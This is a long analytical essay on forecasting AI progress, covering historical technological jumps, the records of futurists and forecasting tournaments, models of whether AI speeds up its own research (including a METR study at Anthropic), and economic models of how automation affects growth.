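Ordinary shocks make a forecast gradually less accurate, but a sudden jump can make it useless at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched for jumps in 38 historical trends and measured them in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

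AI Impacts found ten events that clearly put some measure more than 100 years ahead of its trend, and 32 per cent of the trends it studied contained at least one such jump. The rate for technology in general is probably much lower, because AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* finds a big jump in 12 of 50 technologies, and its author guesses that a closer look would confirm about four of them as large and clear. That would be 8 per cent of the technologies, which the author suspects is still too high.

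The AI trends in the collection were smooth. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, did not put image recognition more than ten years ahead of its earlier trend either, though AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

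Some jumps were foreseeable to anyone watching the right trends. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903 but couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Range and speed had both improved gradually, but the record jumped when range passed the threshold for a non-stop crossing.

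Extrapolating from earlier explosives would not have predicted the power of nuclear weapons, which used a source of energy that physicists had only just discovered. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

AI could produce a sudden jump, as the aeroplane did, even if its test scores keep rising steadily. For example, a company might check an AI system's work until the system is right 99 per cent of the time. Years of steady improvement may change little at that company before the system reaches that level.

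### What futurists added to the trends

The programmer Dan Luu graded the old predictions of well-known futurists and found that most did terribly. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a technological singularity, scored 7 per cent for accuracy, although admirers often credit him with 86 per cent. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent.

Kurzweil's extrapolation of human lifespans went wrong because he overstated a nearly linear trend and assumed it would accelerate. He wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from reducing early deaths, which can't go on extending the longest lives.

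He also predicted accelerating progress in computer chips, using a curve that depended heavily on one data point from before silicon chips, when chip engineers already expected speed gains to slow. Luu concludes that detailed knowledge of a field is a better basis for prediction than a general belief in exponential growth. His best example is the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his predictions right. But Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia and the successful forecasters from his own memory, so the difference between the groups may be smaller than it looks.

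Grading old predictions also takes a lot of judgement. In a Cold Takes post, Karnofsky reviews the records of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concludes that they did about as well as a thoughtful person might do at some random task. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, would score track records quite differently. Luu's account of how particular forecasts failed seems more reliable than his percentages.

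Trends may still be a better guide than expert excitement about new science. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that *MIT Technology Review* had a poor record of picking breakthrough technologies. It suggests forecasters might do better by watching how technologies become economically feasible, for example through rapid improvements in electronic components.

### Forecasts of AI test scores

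In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
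|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were less accurate. They weren't sceptical of all technology, since they were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

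Across the 38 questions with known answers, neither individual forecasters nor the median of their forecasts beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. This is good evidence for extrapolation over unaided judgement, but an algorithm that predicted no change also beat the individual forecasters. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where a forecast of little or no change is usually right.

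Forecasters did much better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people with the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
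| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were predicting only a year ahead, and many already expected very rapid progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their forecasts were close on most test scores, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold.

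Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure for revenue, which was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

People who expected such machines before 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected them later. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will transform the economy, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Similarly, accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risks.

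Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it found that progress was moving at two-thirds of the pace the scenario predicted. At that rate, a milestone that the scenario puts two years away would take three. This error was smaller than the superforecasters' error, but large enough to move a forecast from 2027 to 2028.

On Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, the median date for a "weakly general" AI system was around 2026 in the months after GPT-4 appeared. It has since moved to 2028, even though AI test scores have risen enormously. The question requires a single system to pass several particular tests, including a strict conversation test and an old video game, and developers have little reason to attempt that combination. The date may have moved later because the milestone is awkward to reach, or because forecasters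 have learned that high scores mean less than they thought, but the median alone doesn't show which.

A median forecast can also hide wide disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for a hard coding test are low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expect AI systems to score at least 60 per cent on it by 2030.

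### One method, three answers

A forecaster who trusts trends still has to decide which trend to extend. Three reasonable choices lead to very different futures.

One trend to extrapolate is output per head in rich countries. In the United States it has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century, through electrification, two world wars and the spread of computers. If this growth continues, the average American will be a little over four times as rich in 2100 as today. That would be a large change, but nothing in the series suggests a break from the trend.

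Another choice is the total output of the world over thousands of years. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a curve to estimates going back to 10,000 BC. Over that period, growth itself sped up as the economy got larger. The simplest equation with this property is

dY/dt = a × Y^(1 + B)

Here Y is world output, and a and B are positive constants. The growth rate is g = a × Y^B, so a bigger economy grows faster. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and output becomes infinite after

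T = 1 / (B × g) years

Roodman's full model adds random shocks, and its median date for infinite output is 2047. Output can't be infinite, so the date is best read as a warning that growth could accelerate dramatically, not as a literal forecast.

The third choice is AI capability. Time horizons and the ECI imply systems that can attempt month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028. This forecast is compatible with either of the other two, because a capability index doesn't measure output. The other two contradict each other, because the economy can't both grow at its usual rate and grow explosively in the middle of this century.

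Vinding's strongest evidence against an explosion is that world growth has slowed. It averaged more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 3 per cent in the 2010s. The world economy has doubled roughly three times since 1960, and he argues that growth had never before slowed over three doublings.

The formula for T shows how badly this fits Roodman's curve. If B is one half, growth of 5 per cent in the mid-1960s put infinite output 40 years away, in about 2005. Today's growth of 3 per cent puts it 67 years away, in the 2090s, so the projected date has become almost 90 years later over a period of 60 years. The world economy would already have to be growing at 9 or 10 per cent a year for a smooth curve of this kind to reach infinite output in 2047.

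Most of the slowdown in economic growth came from slower growth in output per head rather than in population. World population growth fell from about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s to 1.2 per cent in the 2010s, which accounts for 0.8 of the roughly 2 percentage points by which economic growth fell.

On balance, slower population growth weakens Roodman's extrapolation. The usual explanation for the long acceleration in economic growth is a loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food and goods, and those support more people. In the twentieth century, people who got richer began to have fewer children, which broke the loop. AI might restore it if extra output could buy more machine researchers, but that is an argument about how AI would affect the economy, and the 12,000 years of data contain no examples of this happening.

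Other curves that accelerate towards infinity have failed too. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked later that decade, and the world has a little over 8 billion people. Grace found that the size of British warships followed a similar curve, which implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Shortly before then, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Nobody seems to have built a larger ship for about 40 years.

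Every such curve has to fail before its final date, so the acceleration could still have been real. The population curve, for example, had fitted several centuries well. But these failures show that we can't tell from the curve when growth will stop following it, which is a reason to be wary of AI forecasts in which each doubling takes less time than the last.

The 2 per cent trend has a better recent record, and it continued through the arrival of several technologies that people expected to bring radical change. But people did almost all the research during that period. If AI systems took over much of that work, we could not use the series to predict what happens next. The trend should still be the default forecast of output, and anyone who predicts a break should explain what would cause it.

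### What height of the line matters?

In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they object that nobody knows what height of the line corresponds to the outcome they fear. For example, researchers could forecast a language model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, but they couldn't work out from it how well the model would play chess without running the model.

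Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, has a related doubt about trends in how impressive AI systems are. He has often seen one AI researcher call a result huge while another called it minor, so he thinks experts would disagree about any scale for measuring impressiveness. AI also gains abilities in a different order from people. Programs beat the world's best chess players years before any could reliably tell a cat from a dog.

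The time horizon partly answers both objections. Karnofsky himself imagined AI systems that could do anything a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on, although he thought such progress could be confusing to forecast from. METR's scale is similar, and an hour of skilled work means much more to most people than a perplexity score. Researchers can no longer dismiss the whole scale as a matter of taste, though they can still argue about whether the tasks resemble real jobs.

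Karnofsky's solution is to extrapolate underlying quantities, such as the size and cost of AI models. He compares this to watching water heat up. Water doesn't bubble at 150 degrees Fahrenheit, but anyone who knows that it boils at 212 can predict that it soon will. Similarly, in January 2020, a few people foresaw overflowing hospitals by extrapolating from early COVID-19 case counts. Both examples show how a trend can predict something that has no trend of its own. But people had boiled water before, and earlier epidemics had filled hospitals. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows the equivalent threshold for transformative AI.

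When a trend is steep, a forecaster can be very unsure what level of ability matters and still have good reason to think that AI will reach it soon, provided that the trend continues at the same rate and measures the right thing. Suppose that two forecasters disagree by a factor of 100 about the time horizon that a system would need to replace a company's programmers. That is 6.6 doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, their dates differ by a little over two years. In a quantity that grows by 3 per cent a year, like the world economy, the same disagreement would separate their dates by more than 150 years.

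The second condition is harder to meet. At the growth rates measured on OpenAI's own research tasks, the 50 per cent horizon would double in five months, while the 80 per cent horizon would take almost two years. If these very rough rates continued, a hundredfold increase would take less than three years at 50 per cent success and about 13 years at 80 per cent.

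## Does AI speed up its own progress?

These projections assume constant doubling times. If AI systems take over more of the research that produces their successors, each doubling could take less time than the last, and forecasts based on past rates would give dates that are too late. This applies Good's argument about machines that design better machines to doubling times. Researchers can partly test it because AI companies already use their own systems for research.

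Participants in the debate agree that AI helps with AI research, but disagree about whether it helps enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that most technologies arguably contribute to their own improvement, as when engineers use computers to design better computers. They reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps getting faster even if the supply of human researchers and computing stops growing.

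### When a loop feeds itself

Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that S doubles when developers need only half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues use, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. In a standard economic model of research, S improves at the rate

dS/dt = k × R^λ × S^(1 − β)

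Here R is research effort and k is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Better software lets a company run more of them, or cleverer ones, on the same chips, so let R grow in proportion to S. After each doubling of S, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of

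2^(β − λ)

Doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. The table shows what happens when β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 39 months | 15 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | Under 2 months | Just under 3 years |

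This ratio is essentially the number missing from Good's fourth step. If it is 1.2, software in the model becomes infinitely good after 46 months, so the model must stop applying before then, just as Roodman's curve must stop applying before it reaches infinity.

AI can cause a dramatic burst of progress even if r is below 1. Suppose r is 0.7, β is still 1, and AI suddenly gives a company ten times as much research effort. Progress immediately becomes 10^0.7, or about five, times as fast. It then slows with each doubling and returns to its old pace after nearly eight doublings, when the software is more than 200 times better. Those doublings take about two years instead of four.

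### Are ideas getting too hard to find?

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They calculated that keeping computer chip density doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found falling research productivity in farming and medicine. Thorstad cites this decline as one of his main reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion.

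However, falling research productivity doesn't by itself put r below 1. When S grows steadily, the model implies that

r = growth rate of S / growth rate of R

From the early 1970s to the mid-2010s, chip density doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density (an r of about 5), even though ideas got harder to find. Progress in chips didn't accelerate explosively because people did most of the research, and denser chips didn't produce proportionately more researchers.

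For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, the boundary value. They use an estimate that software efficiency triples every year and assume that research effort has also roughly tripled each year, since staff numbers and computing have both grown at about that rate. Neither figure is precise enough to show which side of the boundary r is on.

Thorstad also argues that the slowest part of a process will hold up the rest, and that chips will run into physical limits. He points out that exponential growth in computing has produced only roughly linear gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. The chess example depends on the scale used to measure skill, which was Chalmers's worry about all such comparisons. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so gaining 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, and linear gains in rating are exponential gains in those odds.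 Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer.

### Computing as a second input

Researchers need computers to test their ideas. Let L be the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and E the computing available for experiments, and suppose that

R = L^(1 − a) × E^a

If L grows in proportion to S while E stays fixed, progress accelerates only if (1 − a) × r is above 1. With r at 1.2 and a at one third, the product is 0.8, so each doubling takes longer than the last even though r is above 1.

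This formula is fairly optimistic because it lets labour partly make up for a shortage of computers. If neither can replace the other, R stops growing once there are more researchers than the computers can support. With β at 1, each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before, however many AI researchers the company adds.

Experiments already take up most of the computing that AI companies use for research. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts the share at OpenAI in 2024 at about 90 per cent, with the other 10 per cent going to the final training of models. But that share doesn't show how well clever researchers could manage with fewer experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure this in 2025 from how companies responded to changes in the prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

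One reply is that better software relieves the shortage. If S doubles, a company can train two test models with the computing it used to need for one. This works only if small experiments are a good guide to large models, and there is some evidence that they aren't. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that software progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, new methods might be useless until a company has enough computing to exploit them. Cunningham and colleagues answer that developers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to build them, and might have found other methods if computing had been scarce.

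Computing does not stay fixed in practice either. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, partly because more capable models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This loop could keep software progress going, but it depends on factories, power stations and planning approval. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centres.

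### Data and easy wins

A shortage of good training data could also slow the loop. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in software is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text that models learn from. A company can probably make the gain from filtering only once. But companies can produce more of the exercises used later in training, and AI systems may be able to help design them. This is easiest in mathematics and programming.

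AI may also speed up only some parts of software development. If a process uses half of the computing in training and AI cuts that to almost nothing, training still takes about half as much computing as before, and by Amdahl's law, further progress on that process will barely help. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with designing new kinds of model. Some of the tasks where they expect it to help most also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already gets half of the possible work out of a chip can become at most twice as efficient.

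At first, a temporary spurt in AI progress would show the same pace as the start of an intelligence explosion. The two would differ only later, when the easy gains behind the spurt ran out and progress slowed.

### How strong is the loop now?

In the simple model, research effort doubles whenever software does. That would be true if AI did all the research, but people still do much of it. The strength of the loop therefore also depends on how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves.

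Cunningham and colleagues estimate this with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their data, doubling the level of software adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when a gain of 4.5 points also doubles the company's research effort, or about 15 per cent more effort per point.

To see whether AI has been that helpful, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model didn't help researchers noticeably. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that is right, effort has doubled only once every 8 points, a gain of about 9 per cent a point. The loop would then have a little over half the strength that it needs. Using the same method, the next table shows how much depends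 on the estimate of productivity:

| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Points per doubling of effort | Strength of the loop (1 = self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 33 | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 16 | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 8 | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 4.5 | 1.0 |

In a guest post for the economics blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on the table's scale, which corresponds to multiplying research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6. Readers who believe Anthropic's staff about how much AI helps them will think Naam much too pessimistic, but those who think people exaggerate this help may find his estimate about right.

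There are good reasons to suspect that workers exaggerate how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI but believed that it had sped them up. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the experiment. Looking back, the workers thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. If the index rose by 14 points over that year, these answers imply a loop strength of 0.2.

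The amount of code written is a less subjective measure, but it is no clearer. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive, even though coding is only part of their job. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when a machine can write long programs so easily. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

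The other inputs are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that AI software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise r to about 2.1 and put the loop above the threshold if Anthropic's figure of four is used. But the tenfold estimate fits badly with their other numbers. With training computing growing four- to fivefold a year, it implies that the best index score should rise by about 25 points a year, while a threefold improvement implies about 17. The score has risen by about 14 points a year.

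An average over 16 points also does not show any recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think each point has been adding more to research than the one before, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So they conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period but could soon become self-sustaining.

### What people still do

If AI can't do some essential part of the work, a company can keep doubling its research effort only up to a point. According to OpenAI's records, its agents fail at more than half of the tasks that would take its researchers a few hours. Even on tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, according to Naam, they succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. If a project consisted of 20 such tasks and any failure ruined it, an agent with that success rate would complete about 5 per cent of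 its projects. In practice, agents can notice some mistakes and try again, but they often need a person to redirect them. Naam adds that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completes none entirely on its own.

The evidence on larger tasks is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems. Among the studies they cite, Chenglei Si and colleagues found that AI-generated research ideas scored highly compared with human ones, while Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found weaknesses in AI's judgement and execution. These results fit Salvaggio's doubt that design is a single skill.

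AI systems seem to be getting better at some research decisions. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers in choosing the next step in a research project. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. But a good next step is easier to recognise than a good research programme, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

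If judgement lags behind, AI research could speed up unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help to make AI software more efficient from the broad ones that matter in most jobs. AI can speed up its own progress even if only the narrow abilities improve. AI systems might then get better at tests and at proving theorems faster and faster, but improve no faster than before at running a hospital or a research programme. The gap might not last, because a system that was very good at narrow optimisation might also discover a method of learning that improved everything else.

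### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from a small METR team that studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing, computing and the test results of unreleased Anthropic models. METR takes no payment from the companies it studies, but they give it free use of their models.

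Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that since October 2025, the test scores of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that the pace of progress has roughly doubled on well-defined tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

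METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI's extra help, Anthropic would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before, and that the help multiplied that pace by about 1.6.

Employees thought the effect was far larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, those using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If both figures were right, a twelvefold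 gain in individual productivity sped up progress only 1.6-fold, which would suggest that something other than labour, such as computing power for experiments, was limiting the company.

But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in ideas, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

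### How much does the doubling show?

Lorica reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. This may be because Anthropic was partly catching up. METR warns that the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

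Reasoning models could also account for some of the change. Epoch AI estimates that they have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Anthropic's period of comparison runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it includes models from before the company began building reasoning models. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025, but thinks AI's share has grown since.

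The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise steady trend. He thinks the newer internal models rule out that reading. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

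METR might also be understating the change. Some growth rates seemed to be still rising near the end of its study, and models' usefulness has sometimes grown faster than their test scores. But the index consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, where AI has always progressed fastest.

Many people expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. In a small study in 2025, METR asked forecasters whether effective computing, which combines better software with more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. A doubling at one company makes those probabilities look low, though it was on a different measure and doesn't settle the question.

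Even a confirmed doubling would not show that the loop sustains itself. A single large gain in research effort would double the pace for a while even if r were well below 1, as in the earlier example. An r above 1 would also double the pace, but further doublings would follow. Researchers would need more than one year of data to tell these cases apart. They would have to see whether the pace keeps rising with each new model, and how much of the rise remains after allowing for growth in staff and computing, since Anthropic's computing kept growing, though no faster than before.

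Mowshowitz reads the same evidence much more pessimistically. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, and he sees no obvious obstacle. That extrapolation depends on the recent acceleration continuing, which is the point in dispute.

### The missing evidence

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the removed material. METR also says much of this material was open to several interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

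Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and noted METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. His concern about helping others go faster is serious if METR is right, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would add to the risk that the study was meant to measure. But withholding the details also leaves the public dependent on what the company chooses to reveal.

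METR had already seen a case where that choice mattered. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of automated research. METR compared it with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Cotra, whose METR colleagues did the study, goes further and thinks Anthropic has now passed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

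McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the weeks after METR's report, including where the company stands against that policy. To estimate the strength of the loop, outsiders would mainly need to know how fast the company's software is improving, how it divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of its technical advances comes from AI. Competitors would find the same figures useful, so Anthropic may have the same reason to leave them out of its analysis as it had for withholding evidence from METR's report.

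## Do gains in AI capability raise economic growth?

Anthropic's research may now be moving twice as fast as it did, but the rest of the economy won't necessarily speed up too. Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to explosive growth, in which world output grows by more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times today's rate. Some of the most cautious forecasters expect AI to keep improving quickly but doubt that it will raise growth much while there is still important work it can't do.

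### The weakest link

The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an imaginary economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, the economy may only double in size, because essays are a poor substitute for buildings.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one thing can replace another. If it is 0.5 for essays and buildings, and the price of essays falls by 10 per cent relative to buildings, people buy only about 5 per cent more essays relative to buildings. When the elasticity is below 1, the two are complements, and whichever is scarce limits the value of the whole. Economists call the scarce tasks "weak links".

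Now suppose that an economy consists of 100 equally important tasks with one worker on each, and that the elasticity between them is 0.5. If x is the amount of each task that gets done, total output is

Y = 1 / (average of 1/x)

At first, x is 1 for every task, so output is 1. Then AI takes over half of the tasks and does unlimited amounts of them at no cost, so 1/x falls to zero for those tasks. If the displaced workers stay idle, the average of 1/x is 0.5 and output doubles. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has two workers, the average falls to 0.25, and output rises by a factor of

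1 / (1 − 0.5)² = 4

This gain would add about 7 per cent a year to growth if it were spread over 20 years, or about 32 per cent a year if it happened over five. The faster rate would be explosive, but in either case the extra growth would stop at the end of the period.

The limit on output rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks:

| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stay idle (elasticity 0.5) | Output if they move (elasticity 0.5) | Output if they move (elasticity 0.3) |
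|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 720 times |

The limit disappears at 100 per cent automation. The weak-link argument is therefore a strong reason to expect modest gains from automating some of the economy, but it has little bearing on an economy that needs no human workers.

The larger figures in the table depend on AI labour being free and unlimited. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a general version of the same formula and warns that this assumption can exaggerate the gains. It estimated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million human-equivalent AI workers, far fewer than the human workforce.

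### Why past automation didn't cause an explosion

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, yet growth in rich countries has been fairly steady. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how this is possible with a model in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year produces long-run growth of about 2 per cent, close to the historical American rate.

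As machine-made goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, which keeps growth from speeding up. This effect, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s, helps explain why televisions have become cheap while healthcare and education take up more of people's spending. In one of Aghion and colleagues' examples, workers still earn about two thirds of all income when machines do nearly everything, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

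Weak links can make growth steady, but its rate depends on the constant fraction of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. If that fraction were 12 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same formula would give growth of about 30 per cent, provided that investment in machines could keep up.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to measure how fast machines have taken over tasks from people. They had ChatGPT list the tasks essential to each industry and estimate how far each had been automated in different years, a step they describe as "heroic". By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They estimate that machines improve at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity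 growth since then would not have happened.

The exact figures aren't very reliable. If ChatGPT overestimated the rate of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The broad pattern is more believable. Machines already do most of what workers did in 1950, and the economy still depends on work that machines can't do.

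Jones and Tonetti use the model to estimate how much extreme progress in AI would raise output. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American output, so with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. They estimate that work people could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of output. Automating all of it would raise output by less than 20 per cent at their preferred elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 per cent at 0.5, and would more than triple output at 0.75.

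These estimates leave out what the displaced workers do next. If they could all do the remaining jobs equally well, the gain of less than 20 per cent would be closer to 80 per cent. The estimates also cover only today's uses of software, so they exclude the gains from a new medicine that better software helps to discover.

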